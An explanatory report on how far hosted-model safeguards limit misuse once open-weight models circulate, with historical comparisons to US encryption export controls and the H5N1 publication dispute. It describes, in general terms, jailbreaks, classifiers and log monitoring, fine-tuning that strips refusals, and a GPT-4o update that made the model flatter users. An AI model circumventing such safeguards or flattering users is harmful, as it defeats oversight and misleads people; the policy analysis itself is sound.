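# How Far Safeguards on Hosted AI Models Limit Misuse Once Capable Open-Weight Models Circulate

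## What a provider can correct, and what it loses when weights are public

Companies that offer AI models try to prevent misuse by training the models to decline certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Nearly all of these safeguards depend on the company running the model itself. A *hosted model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, runs only on servers that its developer or a contracted provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, can be downloaded, run, modified and passed on by anyone. Both kinds are in wide use, so a person who meets a refusal from a hosted model can often try the same request on a downloaded one. How much misuse the hosted safeguards still prevent depends on how many people switch and what they give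 up by switching.

The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. When a user types a question, a fairly short program converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Expensive training sets the weights, which hold whatever the model has learned, including its tendency to decline some requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore treats access to the weights as the part of openness that matters most for governance. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source", because many developers who publish weights hold back the training data or code. Outsiders can then run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

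### The path of a hosted request

A provider can limit misuse before anyone sends a prompt by deciding who may use which model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). OpenAI similarly approves customers for sensitive security work through its Trusted Access scheme. But identity checks have limits. When a US order barred foreign nationals from both Anthropic models that same month, the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

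A *classifier*, a smaller AI system, next checks requests from approved accounts for signs of a prohibited task. If Fable 5's classifier flags a request, the user is notified and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic sets the classifier to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that only just gets past it still yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a gentler intervention, in which a classifier's detection of a likely attempt to produce spam or malware leads to extra instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words.

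The request then reaches the model, which has refusals trained into its weights. These refusals can vary by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to decline a broader range of dual-use requests, those that could serve good or harmful ends, from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse, can defeat this layer, so a classifier also checks the model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak results for the model without its production classifiers, so the results probably understate how hard the whole system is to break.

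A provider still has the logs after a hosted model has answered. For computer use and potential cyber misuse, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence campaign whose requests each look innocent. Anthropic may then warn the user or close the account.

The provider can also change the system itself. A *safeguard update*, a correction to a hosted model's protections, reaches every user at once because every request passes through servers the provider controls. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Updates can loosen protections too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced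 a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. Much of the value of hosting is therefore that the provider can repair safeguards after they fail.

### What a download leaves behind

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fault was clear by Sunday the 27th. Staff changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.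 The open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to use it, but it had no way to take back the copies already downloaded. The comparison covers only how each model could be repaired. Casper and colleagues report no such fault in gpt-oss-120b, and the GPT-4o problem was a training mistake that involved no malicious user.

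The rest of the provider's list looks like this once a copy sits on somebody else's computer:

| Protection | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, selective access | Provider chooses who may send requests | Gone: anyone with a copy can run it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the provider's servers | Removable: the user can leave them out |
| Added instructions | Provider writes the system prompt | Removable: the user writes it |
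| Trained refusals | Part of the weights | Removable by further training |
| Monitoring | Provider keeps and analyses logs | Gone for private use |
| Warnings and bans | Provider closes the account | Gone: there is no account |
| Safeguard updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only those who install them |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Can stop new downloads from official sites; existing copies keep working |
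| Gaps left in the training data | Limit what the model knows | Largely survive |

A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are made public, but users can then undo them by *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that even methods designed to resist such changes fail after a few minutes' work with dozens of examples. A professional team can also remove a model's refusals once and publish the result for people without that skill to download, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

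Safeguards on an open-weight model can still limit misuse even though users can remove them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so, and the concern is with highly motivated users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes this effect in a formal model of release decisions. In that model, default safeguards are worthwhile when the casual misuse they deter outweighs the hindrance to legitimate defenders. The baseline uses assumed rather than measured values, with safeguards deterring 62% of opportunistic misuse and reducing defenders' benefit by 13%. Under those assumptions, a release with safeguards does clearly better than one with minimal restrictions.

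Gaps in a model's knowledge last longer than refusals, because a user who wants the missing material must supply it, through extra training or by giving the model documents along with the question. Some oversight may also survive after the weights are public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between running a model on one's own machine, on rented general-purpose servers, and on a platform dedicated to hosting models. A dedicated platform's operator knows which model is running and could cooperate with its developer on monitoring, but there is no such intermediary when someone runs a copy at home.

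The two kinds of model are not as separate as they appear in the table. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can weaken trained refusals there too. Open-weight releases can also weaken safeguards on closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model in private to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### Substitution and marginal risk

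*Substitution* happens when a blocked user switches to another tool that serves the same purpose, such as an open-weight model, a search engine or a textbook. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and information already allow. Kapoor and colleagues introduced it as a test for open-weight models, with closed models and older technologies such as web search as the baseline. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that past studies had mostly failed to compare open-weight models with this baseline. Tse and colleagues (2026) find that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

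If a capable open-weight model already circulates, releasing another equally capable one adds little risk, and a refusal by a hosted model of that level likewise prevents little harm. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks. Its draft severity scale gives a low score for "capability gain" when widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same thing. Comparing a model with what is already available has a weakness, because that baseline moves. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases, even if each release looked acceptable against the one before.

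A simple model shows how substitution eats into a safeguard. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that people make N attempts at misuse on a hosted model, that its safeguards block a share b of them, and that a share s of those blocked succeed with an open-weight model instead. The safeguards then prevent

N · b · (1 − s)

attempts. Take N = 100 and b = 0.9, so that the provider blocks 90. If nobody can switch (s = 0), it prevents all 90. If 80% of the blocked users switch successfully (s = 0.8), 72 of the 90 go ahead elsewhere and the safeguard prevents 18. The provider's own logs would show 90 blocked attempts in both cases. Better filters hardly help at that point: raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 brings the total from 18 to just under 20, whereas lowering s from 0.8 to 0.7 brings it to 27.

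The formula leaves out several things, including delay. Commey treats the time a person needs to find an adequate substitute as random, with a constant rate λ, so that by time t a share 1 − e^(−λt) of people have one. For sophisticated adversaries, the baseline assumption is λ = 0.95 per year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. If that share replaces s, about 71 of the 90 blocked attempts still lack a substitute after three months, 35 after one year and 13 after two. Once an adequate model is available for download, the wait is only the time it takes to set the model up. Defenders whom the provider shuts out must also wait. Commey's central result is that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

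The money and skill needed to run an open-weight model also matter, and they vary widely between models. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which a good home computer can provide. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A blocked user also leaves traces in the provider's logs before moving on, and these may help an investigation, a benefit the formula does not include.

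For the most dangerous tasks, there may be no capable open-weight model to switch to. If only the strongest hosted model can do the job, s stays close to zero for the length of the *capability lag*, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. These omissions all make the formula too pessimistic about hosted safeguards, but another makes it too optimistic. The formula gives every attempt the same weight, but people who persist after a refusal are likely to be more determined and better equipped. If the 18 prevented attempts came from the idly curious, the safeguard has averted much less than 18% of the harm.

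### What open weights offer in return

The provider's loss of control over a copy is also what the copy's users value, so none of this settles whether developers should publish weights. Privacy is the clearest example, since a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send records to an outside company. In remarks to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle rejected the misconception that using an open model makes private data public: "Your data's never leaving your servers."

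Public weights give researchers access that hosted services rarely provide. Studies of how a model works internally often require the weights, and a scientist who keeps a copy can repeat an experiment after the provider has retired its version. Safety filters can also hinder legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that needed a model without such filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. They add that weights alone are not enough for every purpose. Tracing a bias to its origin, for instance, requires the training data, which developers often withhold.

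The evidence on cost is more mixed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and many other companies also signed, argues that organisations should not have to pay frontier-model prices for every task. Many signatories sell computing services or AI products, so they have a commercial stake in the answer. Nagle expects switching to an open model to be expensive at first and possibly cheaper in the long run. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, explains that users who switch stop paying the provider's fees but start paying for computers, engineers, maintenance and checking.

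The letter's signatories also want independence from any single provider, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates their concern. A provider that can withdraw a model from a criminal can also withdraw it from a paying customer, whether by its own decision or on a government's order. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't face that risk. On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that outside researchers can find flaws a closed developer misses. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise disputes that open-weight systems are inherently less secure. Openness may well help people find flaws, but a corrected open-weight model protects only those who choose to install it, and the signatories themselves concede that developers can't control weights after release.

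## US export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

Once someone posted a strong encryption program on the internet, neither its author nor a government could take back the copies, a problem that model weights raised again decades later. The United States nevertheless restricted exports of such programs until 2000, while foreign companies wrote their own and foreign users downloaded American ones. The dispute is well documented, including how well the permitted products protected their users, how many foreign substitutes existed and what damage remained fifteen years later.

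Encryption scrambles a message using an algorithm and a *key*, a string of zeros and ones that works like a password. For most of the twentieth century, its main users were armies and governments. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. A year later, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design that businesses could use too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM reportedly shortened the key from 128 bits in its earlier cipher to 56 bits after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

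*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts that the government first wanted the kind of control over cryptographic research that it claimed over atomic energy. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publishing, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. Officials then turned to exports, where they already had legal powers.

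### Licences and short keys

The State Department licensed exports of weapons, and until the 1990s it put virtually all encryption in the same category. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, longer than many businesses would wait. Software companies that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer was. The law did not require the department to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere, and therefore how much risk the sale would add. The Commerce Department, which handled civilian goods with military uses, did have to consider whether a product was available abroad.

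The government said it restricted encryption exports so that it could keep reading foreign communications. In a declaration quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) ruling, a senior State Department official said that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets keep information from US intelligence. But companies increasingly needed encryption for ordinary commerce, and officials came to use key length to decide which products could be exported. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for products with keys of at most 40 bits. Software companies then built weaker versions for export. Netscape's web browser, for example, used a 40-bit key in its default exportable mode.

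A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows of no flaw in the algorithm can try them one after another and will succeed, on average, halfway through. Each added bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit DES key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to find as a 40-bit key. At 88.8 billion keys per second, the average speed of a purpose-built machine in 1998, trying every 40-bit key takes 12 seconds and trying every 56-bit key takes nine days. Trying every 64-bit key takes more than six years, and trying every 128-bit key takes about 10^20 years. Longer keys require almost no extra computation from users, so the export limit greatly reduced their protection without saving them any meaningful effort.

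### Public attacks on the permitted keys

Researchers set out to show how weak the exportable keys were. In 1995 Damien Doligez, in France, recovered the 40-bit key of a Netscape session in eight days with 112 workstations. Netscape, which wanted looser rules, estimated that such a break would cost at least $10,000 in computing time. In January 1996 an MIT student, Andrew Twyman, broke a 40-bit key in under eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. Golombek (1996), in *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*, circulated a press release in which the computer's manufacturer put the cost at $584. The manufacturer had spread the computer's price over three years and counted only the share for the 7.7 days used. It left out electricity and labour, and it had a commercial interest in a low figure.

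A year later, the time needed to break a 40-bit key had fallen to three and a half hours. Goldberg (1997) announced the break in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* and reported that the decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." The break used about 250 idle machines, most at the University of California, Berkeley, where Goldberg was a graduate student.

The 56-bit keys took more effort. Volunteers spread the search over thousands of computers connected by the internet, and the first two efforts took months. The New York Times (1997) judged that a key that survived for about 250 days would do for a company hiding its earnings until the next day's announcement, but not for the formula for Coca-Cola. Clayton, in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, collected the results of these contests, and the main ones show how quickly the times fell:

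| When | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 40-bit | 112 workstations | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 machines | 3.5 hours |
| 1997 | 48-bit | Up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days |
| 1997 | 56-bit (RC5 cipher) | Tens of thousands of machines | About 250 days |
| 1997 | 56-bit (DES) | Up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | Tens of thousands of machines | 39 days |
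| July 1998 | 56-bit (DES) | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit (DES) | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

The purpose-built machine belonged to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the controls. It combined an ordinary PC with about 1,500 custom chips, each testing keys independently. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998), fewer than ten people built it part-time on a budget of about $210,000. They were somewhat lucky to find the contest key after a quarter of the search. The designers expected searches to take four and a half days on average, and faulty chips could make some up to three times slower. The machine also worked outside the contest, recovering keys for encrypted Excel and Word files when its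 operators knew only which program had made them.

EFF built its DES-cracking machine to rebut official testimony. In June 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh and NSA Deputy Director William Crowell told a House committee that the government could not break DES encryption by trying every key, citing a months-long volunteer effort as evidence that this was impractical. In 1998, Justice Department official Robert Litt told a Senate subcommittee that the FBI did not have the 14,000 computers that a single message had required. EFF's machine needed far less equipment, and its design was published in a book that anyone could buy.

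Clayton notes a widespread belief that major governments had owned such machines for years. If so, the key-length limit may at first have left exported products readable by the NSA and few others. By 1997 students could also read messages encrypted with 40-bit keys, so a foreign bank that used an exportable product was exposed to criminals as well as American intelligence.

### Source code in books and in court

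In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread over the internet. PGP used keys far longer than the export rules permitted, and its 128-bit cipher had been developed in Switzerland. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for over a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's human-readable source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily convert back into a computer file. The government did not try to stop publication.

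The State Department made the same distinction between paper and disk in Philip Karn's case, letting him export a book containing encryption source code but not a diskette with the same code. Karn objected that the algorithms were already widely available abroad. A district court said that the harm from spreading encryption was a foreign-policy judgment, which it would not second-guess regardless of what was already available. Karn's argument therefore failed in court, although nobody had disproved it. The exemption for paper also shows that the government sometimes accepted a weak barrier, since a foreign reader could scan the code from the book with some effort.

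Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system itself. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a paper, as source code and as instructions in English. The State Department first said that all three needed a licence, but later dropped the requirement for the paper only. Under Commerce Department rules adopted in 1996, posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach also counted as an export.

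In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that source code written by cryptographers for other cryptographers is expression under the First Amendment. It therefore found that the licensing rules were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Once an application reached the President, there was no deadline for a decision, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. The dissenting judge thought exporting source code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use it to protect their messages and not to express ideas.

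Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed licences for the programs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harms are real and that its rules would reduce them directly and materially.

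The courts put pressure on the government, but neither case produced a final ruling against the controls. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel's opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court for review under the new rules.

### Clipper, foreign products and the retreat

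The Clinton administration tried for several years to permit strong encryption while keeping a way to read it. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit encryption system for which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. The government adopted it as a standard, but few customers wanted it. In 1996 the President moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but the conditions at first stayed much the same, and officials continued to disregard whether similar products were available abroad. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop *key recovery*, a way for a third party to obtain a user's key. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products, two months after EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key in under three days. By then many customers abroad wanted 128-bit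 keys.

Foreign companies could supply strong encryption. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) searched the web, trade magazines and product guides, and requested reports through cryptography mailing lists. They counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average.

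The survey is good evidence that a determined foreign buyer had alternatives, but much weaker evidence of how many buyers switched, because it counted products and not sales. Only about a fifth of the 805 products definitely offered strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Hoffman and colleagues also summarise a 1996 study in which the Commerce Department and the NSA, which had the opposite interest, found that American software still dominated world markets. The agencies warned that some foreign products were less secure than labelled, though buyers who could not test them might choose them anyway.

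The best example of customers switching to a foreign supplier is the German company Brokat. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had barely existed four years earlier. It had entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, which means the US controls had helped to create a substitute for American products. By 1998 it had half of the European market. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so American companies had also lost sales of the banking software around it.

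On 16 September 1999, three months after Hoffman and colleagues published their count, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would largely stop using key length to decide which products could be exported. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the count as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls. The government was also under pressure from Congress, where five House committees had approved versions of a bill on encryption exports, although two had rewritten it to allow strict controls. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau also point to open-source software, which had many scattered authors and no single manufacturer for the government to license, and to the military's wish to buy secure commercial products at commercial prices.

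The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, a company could sell retail products of any key length to customers anywhere except in seven countries that the US listed as supporters of terrorism. People who posted free source code online only had to notify the government. The government kept its reviews before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for strong encryption sold to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

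### Whether the controls worked

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years and reduced the use of encryption inside the United States as well as abroad. The policy can look bound to fail because PGP was on the internet from 1991 and strong foreign products followed.

In their account, a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling separate versions at home and overseas was expensive, especially since the two had to work together, and it made clear to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior one. Security also had to be designed into a product from the beginning. Many companies therefore built one product that they could export and sold it everywhere. Americans could legally use any encryption they liked, but the programs they bought often included little of it.

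Weak encryption also suited the NSA better than strong encryption would have, although even weak encryption made its work harder. An agency that intercepts communications in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide whether to keep a message. Encryption marks a message as interesting when few messages are encrypted, but when most are, the agency can no longer sort them as they arrive, even if they use 40-bit keys that it can break one at a time. The controls mattered to the agency because they slowed the spread of encryption in ordinary products, which carried most of the traffic. PGP barely changed that as long as few people used it.

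Other critics agreed that the controls had this effect. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption. The Commerce Department and NSA study also accepted that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving security. Critics had some reason to exaggerate the effect, since a policy that holds back security for everyone is easier to attack than one that does nothing. But the claim is more credible because people on both sides of the dispute described the same mechanism.

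Nobody measured how much of the delay came from the controls. Diffie and Landau also point out that encryption was hard to build into communication systems and became worthwhile only once nearly everyone had it. They described the protected share of the world's communications as "minuscule" in 2000, the year of the liberalisation, so the controls can't have been the only obstacle. A delay of several years in mass-market products seems likely, but any exact figure would be a guess.

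### The export modes left behind

The delay caused harm that outlasted the policy. When a browser opens a secure connection, it first agrees with the server on a method of encryption. Web servers built in the 1990s offered an export-grade method for foreign browsers that could use nothing stronger. After 2000 almost nobody needed this option, but many operators left it on.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on modern browsers that exploited the leftover export-grade option. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, who tracked its effects at the University of Michigan, credit the discovery to Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French institute INRIA and collaborators. An attacker positioned between browser and server, for example on a shared wireless network, changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys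 must be longer than DES keys to be equally strong, because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. A flaw in some browsers made them accept the weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor it, pose as the server and read or change the traffic.

Clayton records a research project that used 292 computers to factor a 512-bit number and took more than five months for the factoring stage. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that factoring a number of that size cost about $100 by 2015.

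The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that 36.7% of 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates still supported export-grade RSA, a share that surprised the people who measured it. Most of these sites appeared to sit behind content delivery networks, which serve pages for many sites, so a few companies could fix much of the problem quickly. Adrian puts the share at 6.5% one week after the announcement and 1.8% a year later. These figures count servers that offered the weak option. An attack also required a flawed browser and an attacker on the network between the browser and the server, so the share of connections in danger at any moment was far below 36.7%.

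Adrian, Bhargavan and others soon found a related attack, Logjam, which they describe in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It exploited an export-grade form of the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, in which a browser and server use a set of public numbers, called a group, to agree on a secret. After a week of calculations for one 512-bit group, the researchers could break an individual connection that used it in about a minute. Because 82% of vulnerable servers shared a single group, this was enough to compromise connections to 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. Browser makers responded by rejecting short groups.

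Servers first offered the weak methods because of the export controls, but the controls were not the only cause of either attack. Server operators had fifteen years to remove the old options, and FREAK also needed a browser bug. The people exposed in 2015 were ordinary web users, many of them American.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Writers on AI often cite the encryption dispute as a precedent. In 2026, after a US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, published a sponsored post that cited it. The writer argues that governments cannot control the export of mathematics, because researchers publish it and competitors rebuild it independently. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts a similar outcome for downloadable models, without relying on the precedent.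 It argues that buyers could get around export controls through theft or intermediaries, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse.

The comparison holds for copies of an existing program or model. A grand jury could investigate Zimmermann but had no way to remove PGP from computers abroad, and an export order can't remove a downloaded model either. If anything, weights are easier to pass on over today's internet than PGP was in 1991, although a large model needs much better hardware to run. The book exemption applies less well to weights. A 60-gigabyte file would fill about 30 million pages if printed at two characters per byte and 4,000 characters per page. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also depended on the fact that people read source code, and they don't read weights in the same way.

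Building a substitute from scratch is much harder for a frontier model than it was for encryption software. A doctoral student devised Snuffle, and a programmer new to cryptography wrote PGP. Anyone who understood a published algorithm could write a working version on an ordinary computer, which helps to explain why Hoffman and colleagues found products from 35 countries. Readers of a paper about a frontier model would also need data, skilled staff and large amounts of scarce computing power to train their own. Restricting a few developers could therefore delay substitutes for a model, which it could never do for an algorithm. Once one capable developer publishes its model's weights, however, users can simply copy them, and the difficulty of training no longer offers any protection. Training requirements may also be a less dependable barrier than they seem, since DeepSeek reached the frontier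 with limited computing power, according to Just Security.

Hosted models also give a government a form of control that it lacked in the 1990s, as the ISACA post itself points out. Officials then argued about whether a product could leave the country, whereas a provider can now cut off a hosted model everywhere in one evening. Nobody could cut off PGP that way. An open-weight model is most like PGP, while a hosted model is most like Netscape's browser, which came from an identifiable company that had to follow the rules.

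Encryption and AI models also differ in their balance of benefit and harm. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it does not break into a computer or help design a pathogen. The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, reviewed the policy in 1996 and concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. That conclusion does not automatically apply to AI models, which can help to exploit flaws in other people's systems as well as to find and repair them. Weakening encryption also exposes the people it protects. The 40-bit limit made every foreign user's messages easier to read, whereas a model's refusal to write an exploit does not make the user's own computer less secure, unless the user needed the exploit to test it.

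The encryption record is most useful for showing whom a restriction reaches. People who badly wanted strong encryption could get PGP or a foreign product, while most others used whatever came with their software. That suited an intelligence agency interested in the bulk of ordinary traffic. The same pattern is less reassuring for AI misuse, where the main worry is a small number of determined people. Casual users of hosted models, though, may resemble the many people who kept using 40-bit browsers because they did not look for anything else.

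## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird flu experiments

The encryption rules restricted programs that worked once installed. Governments have also tried to restrict scientific papers, whose readers learn how to do something dangerous but still need the skill and materials to do it. The best-known attempt began in late 2011, when two research groups with US government funding submitted papers on how a deadly bird flu virus could spread between mammals. A US advisory board asked the authors and journals to leave out key details, but it reversed itself about three months after the request became public, and both papers appeared in 2012.

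### What the two groups found

H5N1 bird flu began infecting people in 1997. It spreads easily among birds but rarely from person to person, and nearly everyone known to have caught it had been close to infected poultry. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases, 364 of them fatal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. That is a death rate of 59% among confirmed cases, which exclude any mild infections that nobody tested for.

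Scientists did not know whether H5N1 could evolve to spread easily between people. If it could, governments had good reason to spend more on vaccines and preparation. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases therefore funded research on the question by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Both used ferrets, which respond to influenza somewhat as people do. Working separately and with different methods, each group found genetic changes that let a modified virus pass through the air between ferrets in separate cages.

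The modified viruses were less dangerous than early descriptions suggested. Kawaoka's, a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu strain, did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus spread less readily than ordinary seasonal flu and caused milder disease. Neither experiment could show how the viruses would behave in people, but the results established that fairly few changes could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, which had been uncertain.

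### The request to withhold details

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government on dual-use biological research, reviewed the two manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. It unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints that announcement and the other main official statements.

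In January 2012 the board's members explained their reasoning in the journal *Science*. They thought that much of the benefit came from knowing that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, since governments could prepare on that basis alone, and that the danger came from knowing how to make it adapt. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and urged the government to create a secure way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them.

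The board could only advise, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which adopted the recommendation, had no authority over journals. The department had once before tried and failed to persuade a journal not to publish a sensitive paper. *Science*, which had Fouchier's manuscript, and *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's, delayed publication voluntarily. On 20 January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this line of work. The pause eventually lasted a year.

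The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's health research agency, had paid for the experiments but did not recognise that the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their manuscripts. By then officials could no longer change the experiments or decline to fund them, so the government had few good options.

### Why redaction failed

In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers, other experts and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security they read the full and redacted manuscripts. They concluded that redaction would not work for these two papers, mainly because no system existed to give the details only to vetted readers. Laboratories around the world watch for dangerous flu strains, and somebody would have had to decide which of them qualified, send them the information securely and keep it confidential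 afterwards. The participants saw no way to set this up quickly.

A partly restricted paper does not fit easily into American law. Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive, the government is supposed to leave basic research unrestricted or, in rare cases, classify it. The Congressional Research Service explains that export controls exempt fundamental research, but that government-funded work loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Researchers might then need a licence to share the details with a foreign colleague, even one in the same American laboratory. Export controls could therefore have obstructed a scheme for sharing information with flu experts worldwide.

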